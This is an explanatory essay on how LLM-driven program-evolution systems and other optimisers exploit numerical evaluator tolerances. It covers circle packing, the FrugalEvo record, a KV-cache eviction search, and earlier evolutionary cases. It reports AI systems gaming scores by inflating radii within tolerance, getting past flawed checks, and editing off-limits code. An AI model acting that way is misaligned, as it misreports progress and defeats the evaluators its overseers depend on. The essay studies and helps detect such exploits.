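# How optimising agents exploit the tolerances of numerical evaluators

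## Agents, numerical evaluators and the reasons for tolerances

A numerical evaluator is a program that checks a proposed solution against a problem's constraints and returns a score. An optimising agent repeatedly proposes solutions, reads their scores and keeps those that score higher. Researchers use this arrangement to look for mathematical constructions and to write faster code, and in recent years large language models have come to propose many of the solutions.

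Most evaluators accept small constraint violations. An evaluator that checks whether circles overlap may accept an overlap of a millionth, and one that compares a program's output with a reference may ignore differences in the later decimal places. An evaluator's tolerance, τ, is the largest violation it accepts. There are good reasons to have a tolerance, and most of the time it does no harm. But an agent that has run out of real improvements can still raise its score by using up the tolerance, and such a gain is called a tolerance exploit.

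### The evaluation loop

Many of the clearest examples come from program evolution, a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the evaluator's score determines which versions are kept. The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. OpenEvolve is Asankhaya Sharma's open-source reimplementation of it. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) presents another open-source system, from Sakana AI, which aims to find good programs in far fewer attempts.

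A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a description of the problem in ordinary language, a naive starting program, and the evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026).

A good problem to keep in mind is the packing of 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Many studies of program evolution use it as a standard benchmark, according to Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*. A solution consists of 78 numbers, namely a centre $(x_i, y_i)$ and a radius $r_i$ for each circle. Every circle has to stay inside the walls, a condition that appears in *Escher-Loop* (2026) as lower and upper limits on the centre's coordinates and that amounts to one inequality per wall:

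$$x_i - r_i \ge 0, \quad x_i + r_i \le 1, \quad y_i - r_i \ge 0, \quad y_i + r_i \le 1,$$

and no two circles may overlap, which means that their centres lie at least as far apart as their radii add up to. In *ExpEvolve* (2026) this second condition reads

$$r_i + r_j \le \lVert C_i - C_j \rVert,$$

where $C_i$ is the centre of circle $i$. That makes 104 inequalities for the walls and 325 for the pairs of circles. One turn of the loop then goes as follows.

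1. The system picks a parent program from its database, usually one with a high score, and puts the code into a prompt together with the problem description. The prompt in *SeaEvo* (2026) also names the sum that AlphaEvolve reached, so the model has a number to beat.
2. The language model returns an edited version of the parent. This is the candidate program.
3. The system runs the candidate, whose output is a list of centres and radii.
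4. The evaluator goes through the inequalities. If one of them fails, the packing is invalid. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, give an invalid packing a score of −0.1 and a program that produces no packing at all −0.2.
5. If all the inequalities hold, the evaluator adds up the radii and returns the sum as the score.
6. The program and its score go into the database, weaker programs drop out when the database is full, and the system draws the next parent from what remains.

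Ishibashi and colleagues put the usual number of turns at hundreds to thousands. Steps 4 and 5 involve no human judge. The circle-packing evaluator in *EvoAlloc* (2026), for instance, is ordinary deterministic code.

The candidate is often itself an optimiser. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, mostly ran AlphaEvolve in "search mode", where the language model writes a search program. The program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best construction it can, and is scored on that construction. One slow call to the language model can thus start a search through millions of constructions, each needing little compute. The language model and the search program are therefore both optimising against the same evaluator. The search program, which is plain numerical code, can find a construction that passes only because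 of the tolerance, even if the language model wrote nothing suspicious.

Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single program with an inflated score can dominate the selection of parents and so spread its trick throughout the population. They had a second agent review each candidate for hacks of any kind. It flagged 7.8 per cent of the programs written by OpenAI's gpt-5.2-codex in one experimental condition and 16.6 per cent in another, but none of those written by the weaker gpt-5.1-codex-mini. The difference between the models is suggestive at best, because the percentages are averages over two runs per condition, the weaker model wrote only about a hundred programs per run, and the reviewer was gpt-5.1-codex-mini itself.

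### Why evaluators have tolerances

The first reason for tolerances is rounding. An ordinary floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones, and a computer rounds whatever does not fit. It has to round 0.1, because the binary expansion of 0.1 goes on forever, much as 1/3 does in decimals. This is why a computer that adds 0.1 and 0.2 gets 0.30000000000000004.

Rounding error can make a checker reject a valid packing. Suppose a circle of radius 0.1 is centred at $x = 0.2$ and a circle of radius 0.2 is centred at $x = 0.5$, at the same height. The centres are 0.3 apart and the radii add up to 0.3, so the circles touch but do not overlap. In floating-point arithmetic, the distance comes out as 0.3 and the sum of the radii as 0.30000000000000004, so a check with zero tolerance rejects the pair. If both circles move 0.1 to the left, the distance becomes 0.4 − 0.1,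 which also evaluates to 0.30000000000000004, and the pair passes. The result of a zero-tolerance check therefore depends partly on how the numbers happen to round.

Optimisation makes such coincidences common. In a dense packing, most circles touch a wall or a neighbour, because any gap would leave room to enlarge some circle. A constraint that a solution meets with no room to spare is called an active constraint, and the last digit of the computed value determines whether it counts as satisfied.

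Numerical solvers add a larger error. A solver typically approaches the best point by successive approximation and stops once the remaining error falls below some threshold, so its answer may lie slightly inside or slightly outside the permitted region. The best packing program from ShinkaEvolve relies on such a solver, SLSQP, a standard method for optimisation under constraints. *ExpEvolve* includes a variant of the task in which the candidate program proposes only the centres and a linear-programming solver computes the largest radii that fit, which pushes the radii up against their limits.

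A strict evaluator rejects a candidate for even one of these tiny errors. If the tolerance in Wang and colleagues' scoring were set to zero, an excellent packing that missed one inequality by $10^{-17}$ would score −0.1, less than a valid arrangement of 26 tiny circles. That score gives the search no information about how close the packing came to being valid.

Lange and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on what a search gains from a tolerance. Their main run used OpenEvolve's checking script, which allows violations of up to $10^{-6}$. They then tested the winning packing with AlphaEvolve's exact check and found that subtracting $10^{-8}$ from every radius made it exact, with a negligible loss in score. So no two circles had overlapped by more than about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, a fiftieth of what the script allowed, which looks much more like residual solver error than the result of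 a search that exploited the tolerance. They also repeated the search with the exact check, and it came close to the same result but needed more candidates. They conclude that a relaxed version of a problem can guide the search and that a correction at the end can restore exactness.

That evidence comes from one comparison on one problem, and it also suggests that a tolerance in the search is convenient but not necessary, since AlphaEvolve used the exact check from the start and still found a record packing. Rounding doesn't explain the usual size of the tolerance either. A tolerance of $10^{-6}$ is more than ten billion times the rounding error in the two-circle example. It leaves ample room for imprecise solvers, and the optimiser can use whatever room they don't need.

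Wang and colleagues point out that OpenEvolve's tolerance and AlphaEvolve's exact check define slightly different optimisation problems, and they treat them as separate tasks with separate names. Few comparisons of record scores make this distinction.

### Reward hacking without tampering

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what its designers meant it to measure. Recent definitions share this core but divide it into different categories. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, lists exploiting learned reward models, exploiting test suites, manipulating the execution environment, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. The definition in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, covers altering the evaluation machinery, recovering hidden answers, and "exploiting gaps between the task and its checks".

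A tolerance exploit belongs under that last heading. Write $F_0$ for the set of strictly feasible solutions, those that satisfy every constraint exactly, and $F_\tau$ for the set that the evaluator accepts. Every member of $F_0$ should also be in $F_\tau$, but $F_\tau$ is a little larger. The goal is to find the best solution in $F_0$, but the loop rewards the best solution in $F_\tau$. The agent leaves the evaluator untouched and submits something that is in $F_\tau$ but not in $F_0$, which passes the check without solving the problem as stated. Tampering, by contrast, changes the evaluator or its surroundings. For example, the program-repair system GenProg got perfect scores after one of its evolved programs deleted the files that held the correct answers. AlphaEvolve's locked evaluation function prevents direct tampering but not tolerance exploits.

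Some methods of detecting reward hacking can miss tolerance exploits. The operational signal of over-optimisation in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) is that the measured score $\hat{J}$ rises while the true quality $J$, assessed independently, falls. The paper adds that an exploit can also raise $\hat{J}$ and leave $J$ unchanged. This happens, for example, when all the radii in a packing grow by half a millionth. The same layout, shrunk back, is as good as it was before, so an independent assessor would see no decline.

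Intent is no better a guide to what counts as an exploit. *OWE-Bench* counts an exploit attempt only when the agent's commands show its purpose, and it records ambiguous cases separately. This rule is fair for an audit that names offenders, but it would miss most tolerance exploits, because the only "command" may be a call to a solver with ordinary settings. It makes more sense to define a tolerance exploit as a gain in score that comes from violations within the tolerance. By that definition, even the ShinkaEvolve packing got a tiny part of its score from the tolerance, which its makers measured and published.

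### Cases from before language models

Optimisers exploited numerical error long before anyone connected a language model to an evaluator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In several of them, evolution exploited errors in arithmetic.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, some of them for swimming. His physics simulator used the Euler method, which advances time in small steps and treats the rate of change as constant within each step. The resulting error was harmless for typical motion but accumulated for fast motion. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated error drove them through the water at speeds that no real body could have reached.

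Nick Cheney and colleagues met a similar problem with soft robots. To save computation, their simulator based the length of its time step on the number of cells in the robot's body, with longer steps for smaller bodies. Evolution produced bodies of only a few cells. With the longer steps, the lowest cells could sink into the ground between one step and the next. The simulator then pushed them out with a corrective force, which added energy that the robots used to vibrate across the floor. Evolution could therefore change how much error the simulator allowed by changing the robot's body.

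In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect controllers appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number overflowed to zero and the simulator recorded a landing with no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. This error was large, but as in the other two cases, the search never altered the simulator's code.

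Nobody had chosen and written down a τ for any of these programs. The programmers had accepted approximations that were good enough for the behaviour they expected, but the search found other behaviour. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel with 26 cases from across machine learning, that such failures persist in modern models, which may make them worse.

### Where slack arises

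Constraint tolerances, such as the $10^{-6}$ in OpenEvolve's packing script, are the most visible source of slack because they are written explicitly in the code.

Incomplete or imprecise checks are harder to notice. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve. One cause was that a computer can test whether a function is positive only at a finite number of points, so the function can be negative between them. A check can also fail outright. When Ishibashi and colleagues switched off hack detection, some runs with gpt-5.2-codex reported sums of radii above $10^{10}$. No circle in a unit square has a radius above one half, so the radii of 26 circles cannot sum to more than 13. A tolerance of a millionth cannot explain the excess, so the cause must have been a flaw in the check or tampering. The researchers discarded every score above 3, but this filter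 would miss a tolerance exploit, which changes the score only far down the decimal places.

An evaluator that checks a program's output against a reference creates slack when it allows for rounding differences, as benchmarks for GPU code do. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), the most common exploit was computing at lower precision than the task called for. The last source of slack is the pass mark, the minimum quality a solution must reach before the evaluator scores its speed or cost. Quality above the mark doesn't improve the score, so an agent can trade it for speed.

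## How a constraint tolerance becomes extra score

An optimiser can gain extra score from a constraint's tolerance if the constraint is active, meaning that it limits the best possible score. The gain is roughly the tolerance multiplied by the constraint's shadow price, which is the amount the best possible score rises per unit of loosening. If the shadow price is 3, a tolerance of one millionth yields about three millionths of extra score. Loosening a constraint that has room to spare gains nothing. When an evaluator applies one tolerance to all its constraints, the gains from the active ones add up.

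### The general formula

Suppose the problem is to maximise a score $f(x)$ subject to constraints of the form $g_k(x) \le 0$, where $x$ stands for all the numbers in a solution. An evaluator with tolerance τ checks instead whether $g_k(x) \le \tau$. Let $V(\tau)$ be the highest score that a solution can get from this evaluator. Then, for small τ,

$$V(\tau) \approx V(0) + \tau \sum_k \lambda_k,$$

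where $\lambda_k$ is the shadow price of constraint $k$.

To see why, start at the strict optimum. Any small step that raises the score from there must break an active constraint. For smooth functions this means that the gradient of the score, which points in the direction of steepest rise, is a weighted sum of the gradients of the active constraints:

$$\nabla f = \sum_k \lambda_k \nabla g_k, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0.$$

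Now take a small step $d$ that uses up the whole allowance on every active constraint, so that $\nabla g_k \cdot d = \tau$ for each of them. (Such a step exists if the gradients are linearly independent.) The score changes by

$$\nabla f \cdot d = \sum_k \lambda_k \nabla g_k \cdot d = \tau \sum_k \lambda_k.$$

An optimiser needs no knowledge of shadow prices to collect this gain. It only has to keep climbing until the loosened constraints stop it.

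The approximation can fail badly when a constraint is flat at the point where it binds. For example, if the problem is to maximise $x$ subject to $x^2 \le 0$, only $x = 0$ exactly satisfies the constraint. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, $x = 0.001$ also passes, and the gain is a thousand times the tolerance. This can happen in practice, because a programmer who wants two quantities to be equal may well test whether their squared difference is below a millionth, which lets through differences of almost a thousandth.

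A milder version of the same effect can occur in circle packing. The best packing program from ThetaEvolve, the system that Wang and colleagues built on OpenEvolve, gives its solver the overlap condition in squared form:

$$\lVert C_i - C_j \rVert^2 \ge (r_i + r_j)^2.$$

If an evaluator applied its tolerance τ to the squared distances between centres, two circles of radius 0.1 could overlap by about 2.5τ, because a small change in a distance of 0.2 changes its square by only 0.4 times as much. For smaller circles the factor would be larger. The overlap that a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ allows therefore depends on the formula it is applied to.

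### Circle packing with loosened walls and overlaps

For circle packing there is an exact answer, and it takes only a few lines. Let the evaluator allow each circle to stick out through a wall by τ and each pair of circles to overlap by τ:

$$x_i - r_i \ge -\tau, \qquad x_i + r_i \le 1 + \tau, \qquad r_i + r_j \le \lVert C_i - C_j \rVert + \tau,$$

with the same wall conditions for $y_i$. Write $S$ for the largest sum of radii that $n$ circles can reach under the strict rules.

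Any packing that this evaluator accepts becomes an exact packing of a slightly larger square, with sides of length $1 + \tau$, if we subtract τ/2 from every radius, so that $r_i' = r_i - \tau/2$. The sum of each pair's radii falls by τ, so no two circles overlap. Some circles may still stick out of the original square, but by at most τ/2, so they fit inside the larger one.

Enlarging a square by some factor enlarges its best packing by the same factor, so the shrunken radii add up to at most $(1 + \tau)S$. Putting back the τ/2 that each of the $n$ circles lost gives

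$$\sum_i r_i \le (1 + \tau)S + \frac{n\tau}{2} = S + \tau\left(S + \frac{n}{2}\right).$$

The tolerance can therefore add at most $\tau(S + n/2)$ to the score. For a single circle, the largest radius the exact constraints allow is 1/2, and loosening the walls by τ allows 1/2 + τ. This gain of τ matches the bound, $\tau(1/2 + 1/2) = \tau$.

An optimiser can reach this ceiling, because the argument also works in reverse. Stretching the best strict packing about the centre of the square by a factor of $1 + \tau$, then adding $\tau/2$ to every radius, gives a packing that passes every check with no tolerance to spare. The sum of all the shadow prices in the problem is therefore $S + n/2$.

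The same method gives the separate gains from loosening the walls and the overlaps. Loosening only the walls is equivalent to enlarging the square to sides of $1 + 2\tau$, which adds $2S\tau$ to the score. Loosening only the overlaps adds $\tau(n/2 - S)$. With 26 circles, the overlaps account for about two thirds of the total gain.

Because of the $n/2$ in the formula, the problem becomes more exploitable as the number of circles grows. Each extra circle adds τ/2 to the gain, but the sum of the radii grows much more slowly, since the radii of $n$ circles that fit into a unit square add up to at most $\sqrt{n/\pi}$. With a tolerance of one millionth, the gain is about 5 parts per million of the score for 26 circles and at least about 90 parts per million for 10,000.

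### What a millionth is worth with 26 circles

Nobody has proved what $S$ is for 26 circles, so the calculation has to use the best-known value, which is the highest score yet confirmed. EinsteinArena, a public platform where AI agents submit solutions to open problems, lists it as 2.635983085. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* that the platform's agents had not improved on that figure by May 2026. They credit it to AlphaEvolve, which is puzzling because Wang and colleagues give AlphaEvolve's sum as 2.63586276. The figure itself looks sound, though, because Wang and colleagues got 2.63598308 from their own packing under strict rules, which agrees to every digit they print.

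With $S = 2.635983085$, $n = 26$ and $\tau = 10^{-6}$, the ceiling is

$$10^{-6} \times (2.635983085 + 13) \approx 0.0000156.$$

A program can easily get most of this gain by leaving every circle where it is and adding half a millionth to each radius. Touching circles then overlap by exactly a millionth and circles at the walls stick out by half a millionth, which the evaluator accepts. The gain is 26 × 0.0000005 = 0.000013, or 83 per cent of the ceiling. To get the remaining 2.6 millionths, the program would also have to stretch the layout, moving each centre outwards by less than a millionth.

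If the centres stay fixed, 13 millionths is probably also the maximum gain. Suppose the 26 circles of a strict packing can be grouped into 13 pairs of touching circles. Under the loosened rule, the radii of each pair can add up to at most τ more than before, so the total gain is at most 13τ. Such a grouping ought to exist in the best layouts, where nearly all neighbours touch. In the packing that Wang and colleagues found, only one pair of adjacent circles doesn't touch.

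### The FrugalEvo record

FrugalEvo is a program-evolution system designed to get good results for little money. An expensive language model proposes strategies, and a cheap one writes and refines the code. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *FrugalEvo*, report that it packed 26 circles with a sum of radii of 2.635996082 for $1.68 in model calls, and they present this as a new state of the art.

That score exceeds the best-known value by 0.000012997. Adding half a millionth to every radius in the best-known packing would have gained 0.000013000. The difference of three billionths, or about a ten-billionth per circle, could be a margin against rounding errors.

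Chen and colleagues also describe the step that would produce such a match. Their program arranges the circles in five rows with asymmetric displacements and refines the layout with SLSQP. It then fixes the centres, computes the radii by linear programming, and applies "small radius increases within the evaluator's tolerance". They disclose these increases in their results section but not in the abstract, which makes the state-of-the-art claim.

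The paper doesn't state the tolerance, but it credits its mathematical tasks to OpenEvolve, whose checking script allows $10^{-6}$. If the program added half the tolerance to each of the 26 radii, the excess of 0.000012997 over the best-known score implies a tolerance of $0.9998 \times 10^{-6}$. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but confirming the tolerance requires the evaluator's code, and confirming that the underlying layout is the best-known one requires the coordinates.

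Other results from the same experiments fit this reading. When Chen and colleagues gave OpenEvolve and EvoX, another program-evolution system, the same budget and the stronger of their two GPT-5.6 models, the best run of each reached 2.635983. When they switched off parts of FrugalEvo one at a time, three of the four reduced versions had a best score of 2.635983 and the fourth reached 2.635996. The top scores are at two values 13 millionths apart, as one would expect if every successful run found much the same packing and some of them then inflated it.

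With a cheaper pair of models, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, FrugalEvo produced a second packing that scored 2.635990087, which is 7.0 millionths above the best-known value. This excess doesn't correspond to any obvious round number, and Chen and colleagues mention radius increases only for the higher score. A tolerance of a millionth would be more than enough to produce the excess, but this can't be confirmed from the score alone.

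The tolerance may have entered the search at the start of the run, when FrugalEvo has the expensive model analyse the problem description and the evaluator's code to identify the objective and the constraints. Any tolerance in that code would be in the model's input. The prompts tell the models to preserve "hard validity constraints", but a packing with slightly inflated radii breaks no constraint that the evaluator enforces.

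The inflation affects only part of what Chen and colleagues claim. Without it, FrugalEvo's best packing would tie with those of OpenEvolve and EvoX. But FrugalEvo's average over three runs was 2.635989, against 2.635420 for EvoX, the closest competitor. This gap of 0.000569 is 36 times the most that a tolerance of one millionth can add to a score. FrugalEvo did find good packings more reliably for the same money, which was its main purpose.

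### Different rules and the scores they produce

The published scores for this problem were checked under different rules. AlphaEvolve used an exact check, and OpenEvolve allowed a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. ShinkaEvolve's scores may have been checked under a third rule, because Lange and colleagues used OpenEvolve's script for its main run, but Wang and colleagues give its tolerance as $10^{-7}$. The table compares the published scores with the best-known value of 2.635983085. The last two columns are in millionths, and the last one gives $\tau(S + n/2)$, the most that each rule could add to a score.

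| Packing | Tolerance | Reported sum | Difference from best-known value | Most the tolerance could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 0 | 2.63586276 | −120.3 | 0 |
| ShinkaEvolve, exact check | 0 | 2.63597770931127 | −5.4 | 0 |
| ThetaEvolve, strict version | 0 | 2.63598308 | 0.0 | 0 |
| ShinkaEvolve, main run | $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-7}$ | 2.635983283 | +0.2 | 15.6 or 1.6 |
| ThetaEvolve, tolerant version | $10^{-6}$ | 2.6359857 | +2.6 | 15.6 |
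| FrugalEvo, GLM models | $10^{-6}$ (inferred) | 2.635990087 | +7.0 | 15.6 |
| FrugalEvo, GPT models | $10^{-6}$ (inferred) | 2.635996082 | +13.0 | 15.6 |

Every score above the best-known value comes from a rule with a tolerance, and every excess is smaller than the amount the tolerance could add. These excesses are therefore not evidence of a better layout. However, the improvement from AlphaEvolve's packing to the later, best-known one is nearly eight times the most that a tolerance of a millionth could add, so most of it would have to be real even if the later packing had used its full tolerance.

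ShinkaEvolve's two scores come from separate runs, so the difference of 5.6 millionths doesn't isolate the effect of the tolerance. The search under the exact check may have stopped at a slightly worse packing. The correction that Lange and colleagues applied to the main run's packing gives a better measure. Subtracting $10^{-8}$ from each of the 26 radii lowers the score by 0.00000026, to about 2.635983023. The tolerance therefore added roughly a quarter of a millionth to ShinkaEvolve's score, one-fiftieth of what FrugalEvo appears to have gained from it.

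Wang and colleagues searched only on the tolerant version of the task, CirclePacking-T, and then shrank the radii slightly to get a result for the strict version, CirclePacking. They also point out that even a crude correction would have been enough to beat AlphaEvolve. Subtracting a full $10^{-6}$ from every radius would lower the score of their best packing by 26 millionths, to about 2.63596.

Their runs show that a search doesn't always use all the tolerance it has. In the main experiment, which used a language model of 8 billion parameters that kept training during the search, the three runs ended at sums of 2.6359857, 2.6359831 and 2.6359833. The first was 2.6 millionths above the best-known value, about a sixth of the excess the tolerance allowed. The other two ended within about 0.2 millionths of the best-known value, although the evaluator would have accepted a sum more than 15 millionths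 higher.

At this scale the rule can decide who holds the record. ThetaEvolve's strict score of 2.63598308 is lower than ShinkaEvolve's 2.635983283, which includes some slack, but higher than the 2.635983023 that remains after ShinkaEvolve's correction. Wang and colleagues claim a new best-known bound, and on a strict comparison they are right by about 6 × 10⁻⁸. They also note that the two packings look alike. This is hard to see from the headline numbers because the main table in *ThetaEvolve* prints ShinkaEvolve's score as 2.63598283, apparently with a digit missing, while the appendix has 2.635983283. A third figure, 2.63598325, appears in an award entry by Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2026), who present it as a new state of the art, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586.

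Very small improvements on related problems need the same care. Among the new records that Bianchi and colleagues list for EinsteinArena is a packing of 21 circles in a rectangle, where the sum of the radii rose from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255. AlphaEvolve's version of this problem fixes the rectangle's perimeter at 4 and leaves its shape free, and the derivation for the square applies unchanged. The extra score is at most about 12.9τ, so a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ could account for the whole improvement. The gain may well be real, but the scores alone are not enough to tell. EinsteinArena publishes its evaluators, so anyone can look up the rule.

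### Two older examples

The first example comes from a set of test problems for the 2006 IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC 2006), which researchers use to compare evolutionary algorithms under constraints. Problem g03 asks for ten numbers between 0 and 1 whose squares add up to exactly 1 and whose product is as large as possible. The score is the product multiplied by $-10^5$, and lower is better:

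$$\text{minimise } -10^5\, x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{10} \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1^2 + \cdots + x_{10}^2 = 1.$$

The best choice is ten equal numbers, each with a square of 0.1. The product of the numbers is then $0.1^5 = 10^{-5}$, and the optimum is exactly −1.

Floating-point numbers rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so the CEC 2006 rules accept an error of $10^{-4}$ in the equality constraint. The squares may therefore add up to 1.0001. Each of them can be 0.10001, and the score becomes

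$$-10^5 \times 0.10001^5 = -(1.0001)^5 \approx -1.0005001.$$

This is the optimum that the suite lists for g03, and no solution that satisfies the constraint exactly can reach it. The shadow price of the constraint is 5, so the general formula gives a gain of 5 × 0.0001 = 0.0005, which is within about a ten-millionth of the actual gain.

Listing the loosened optimum makes comparisons fair among algorithms that follow the same rule. But if someone mixes the loosened and exact versions of the problem, an algorithm that finds the exact optimum of −1 appears to fall short of the listed optimum by 0.0005, and one that scores −1.0005 appears to have beaten the mathematical limit.

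The second example comes from integer programming, where some variables have to be whole numbers, and here a tiny tolerance can have an effect that anyone would notice. Suppose a company must pay 1,000 to open a pipeline. The variable $y$ is 1 if the pipeline is open and 0 if it is closed, and $x$ is the flow through it. A common way to express that a closed pipeline carries nothing is

$$x \le 10^6\, y,$$

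where the constant $10^6$ is just a number large enough never to restrict an open pipeline.

Solvers for such problems also work in floating-point arithmetic, so they accept a value as whole if it is within a tolerance, typically $10^{-5}$, of a whole number. At $y = 0.00001$, the solver treats the pipeline as closed, but the constraint still allows a flow of $10^6 \times 0.00001 = 10$. If the customers need 10 units, the solver can deliver all of them through an unbuilt pipeline at a cost of $1{,}000 \times 0.00001 = 0.01$ units of money. Practitioners call this trickle flow.

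The tolerance here is ten times larger than OpenEvolve's, but the constant in the constraint multiplies it by a million. If the pipeline could never carry more than 100 units, the modeller could write 100 instead of $10^6$, and the same tolerance would allow a flow of only 0.001.

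## Why exploits often follow genuine gains

Tolerance exploits tend to appear late in a search because they are small. Exploiting a tolerance adds about the same few millionths to the score of a good packing as to that of a poor one, whereas genuine improvements are at first hundreds or thousands of times larger and shrink as the search nears the optimum. Genuine improvements therefore determine which candidates survive until the search stops finding them, after which a gain of a few millionths is enough to rank a candidate first.

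### Two sources of gain

A candidate's score has two parts:

$$\text{score} = q + e, \qquad 0 \le e \le B.$$

Here $q$ is the score the solution would have if it had to satisfy every constraint exactly, $e$ is the extra score from the tolerance, and $B$ is the most the tolerance can add, which for circle packing is $\tau(S + n/2)$. If two candidates differ in $q$ by more than $B$, the one with the higher $q$ scores higher, however much of the tolerance either uses. If they differ by less, the one with the lower $q$ can score higher by using more of the tolerance.

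The most a tolerance can add, $B$, hardly changes during a search, but genuine gains can shrink below it. With a tolerance of a millionth, $B$ is 15.5 millionths for a mediocre layout of 26 circles with a sum of 2.5, and 15.6 millionths for the best-known layout. Suppose a search starts at 2.5, the best possible sum is 2.636, and each round closes a tenth of the remaining distance. The first round gains 0.0136, about 870 times what the tolerance can add. By the 66th round the gain has dropped below 15.6 millionths, so a program can gain more by inflating its radii than by searching for another round. A tolerance a thousand times smaller would only delay that point until the 131st round.

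Real searches are less regular than this, and a new idea for the layout can bring a large gain after a long standstill. A program may also use the tolerance in the first round, for instance because its solver leaves small overlaps. The model predicts only the point at which the tolerance starts to affect the ranking.

### Discovery Loop's records

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes Discovery Loop, a small program-evolution system that tried to beat circle-packing records both where there was plenty of room for improvement and where there was almost none. In each iteration, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets the best packing program so far, a scoreboard and a history of recent ideas, and writes a complete replacement. The new program then has two minutes for each of twelve problems, which involve packing 26 to 114 circles into a unit square. A separate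 checker with zero tolerance verifies the packings.

On all ten problems with 101 or more circles, the system beat the records listed by Packomania, a public database of best-known packings, by 2.4 to 5.4 per cent. For 114 circles, the sum of radii rose from 5.336683 to 5.624188, a gain of about 0.29. Exploiting a tolerance of a millionth could have added at most 0.00006, about 4,600 times less. Even the smallest of the ten gains, for 101 circles, was more than 2,000 times larger than a tolerance exploit could have produced.

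These records were easy to beat, however. The old records for 102, 103, 105 and 106 circles were all lower than the old record for 101, so anyone could have improved on them by adding tiny circles to the gaps in the 101-circle packing. Discovery Loop's simple starting program beat all ten records before the language model changed it. The language model's rewrites then raised the total over all twelve problems from 59.39 to 59.98.

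For 26 and 32 circles, which other researchers have studied far more, Discovery Loop matched or came within a millionth of the records but did not beat them. A tolerance of a millionth would have added more than 15 millionths to either score, enough to make both results look like records. Sander's checker prevented that, so the experiment shows where genuine gains run out but not what a search does next when a tolerance is available. FrugalEvo's inflated packing for 26 circles, which scored 13 millionths above the best-known value, is an example of what can happen then.

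Discovery Loop's progress slowed sharply after iteration 5. Up to that point, Sander had spent $4.96 on the language model and the total had risen by 0.57, or $8.70 per unit of improvement. Iterations 6 to 14 cost $22.76 and added 0.02, or about $1,138 per unit. Because the totals are rounded to two decimal places, the true cost per unit for these later iterations could be anywhere from about $760 to $2,300.

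With a tolerance of a millionth, inflating the packings for all twelve problems would have added about 0.0006 to the total. A genuine improvement of that size cost half a cent in the early phase and about 70 cents in the late phase, when five of the nine attempts produced no new best program. In the first of those five, a copy of the current best program with slightly inflated radii would have become the new best.

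*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar slowdown with 26 circles and a much smaller language model, Qwen3-8B. Its best method, which divides its calls among ten parallel searches, needed 16 generations to reliably reach 95 per cent of the best published score, 85 to reach 99 per cent and 327 to reach 99.9 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent, the remaining gap is about 170 times what a tolerance of a millionth can add, so the tolerance becomes important only when the search is much closer to the best published score.

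### A cache policy that kept everything

In the next case, an exploit also followed a useful program, but this exploit was large and used an unchecked size limit rather than a numerical tolerance.

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token (a word or part of a word). This KV cache uses a lot of memory, so engineers write eviction policies that discard the less important tokens. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for better policies using OpenEvolve. Each candidate returned a list of tokens to keep, and the evaluator measured the model's performance with the reduced cache on RULER, a benchmark for long prompts. In the runs described here, the policies were supposed to discard 83 per cent of the cache. But the evaluator did not count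 the tokens on the list, so a policy that discarded nothing would score as well as a model with its full cache.

The first failure came in a set of four runs of 500 iterations each. Two of them produced policies that scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, compared with 95.7 for the uncompressed model. Poudel and colleagues found this suspiciously close, inspected the tokens and saw that both policies kept all of them. The original code sorted the tokens so that the $k$ most important came last, then returned only those $k$. The language model had dropped the second step, so the function returned the whole list. When the researchers restored the missing step and retested both policies with 88 per cent of the cache discarded, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0. They also changed the evaluator to treat a list of the wrong length as invalid output.

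The second failure came in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1073 the best program was a useful policy that scored 90.7, within about half a point of the best policy the project found. By iteration 1264 a new program led with 95.6, but it was missing the same step. This time the edit was in a function that the starting program marked as off-limits, but OpenEvolve neither told the language model about the marking nor rejected edits that ignored it. The run must also have lacked a working length check, which would have caught the program immediately. Poudel and colleagues discarded the later program and reported the one from iteration 1073 as the run's result. They proposed that OpenEvolve reject edits outside the permitted region and state the rule in its prompt, and that evaluators check for output of the wrong length.

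The exploit followed a genuine gain, which fits the pattern, but its size does not explain the order. In the earlier runs, keeping every token added 27 points to one policy's score and 69 to the other's, while both policies still had plenty of room for honest improvement. An exploit that large would win at any stage of a search, so its timing depended on when the language model happened to drop the step. The exploit at iteration 1264 arose in a separate population and did not descend from the useful program. An exploit can therefore come late because it is rare, not only because it is small.

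### How selection spreads an exploit

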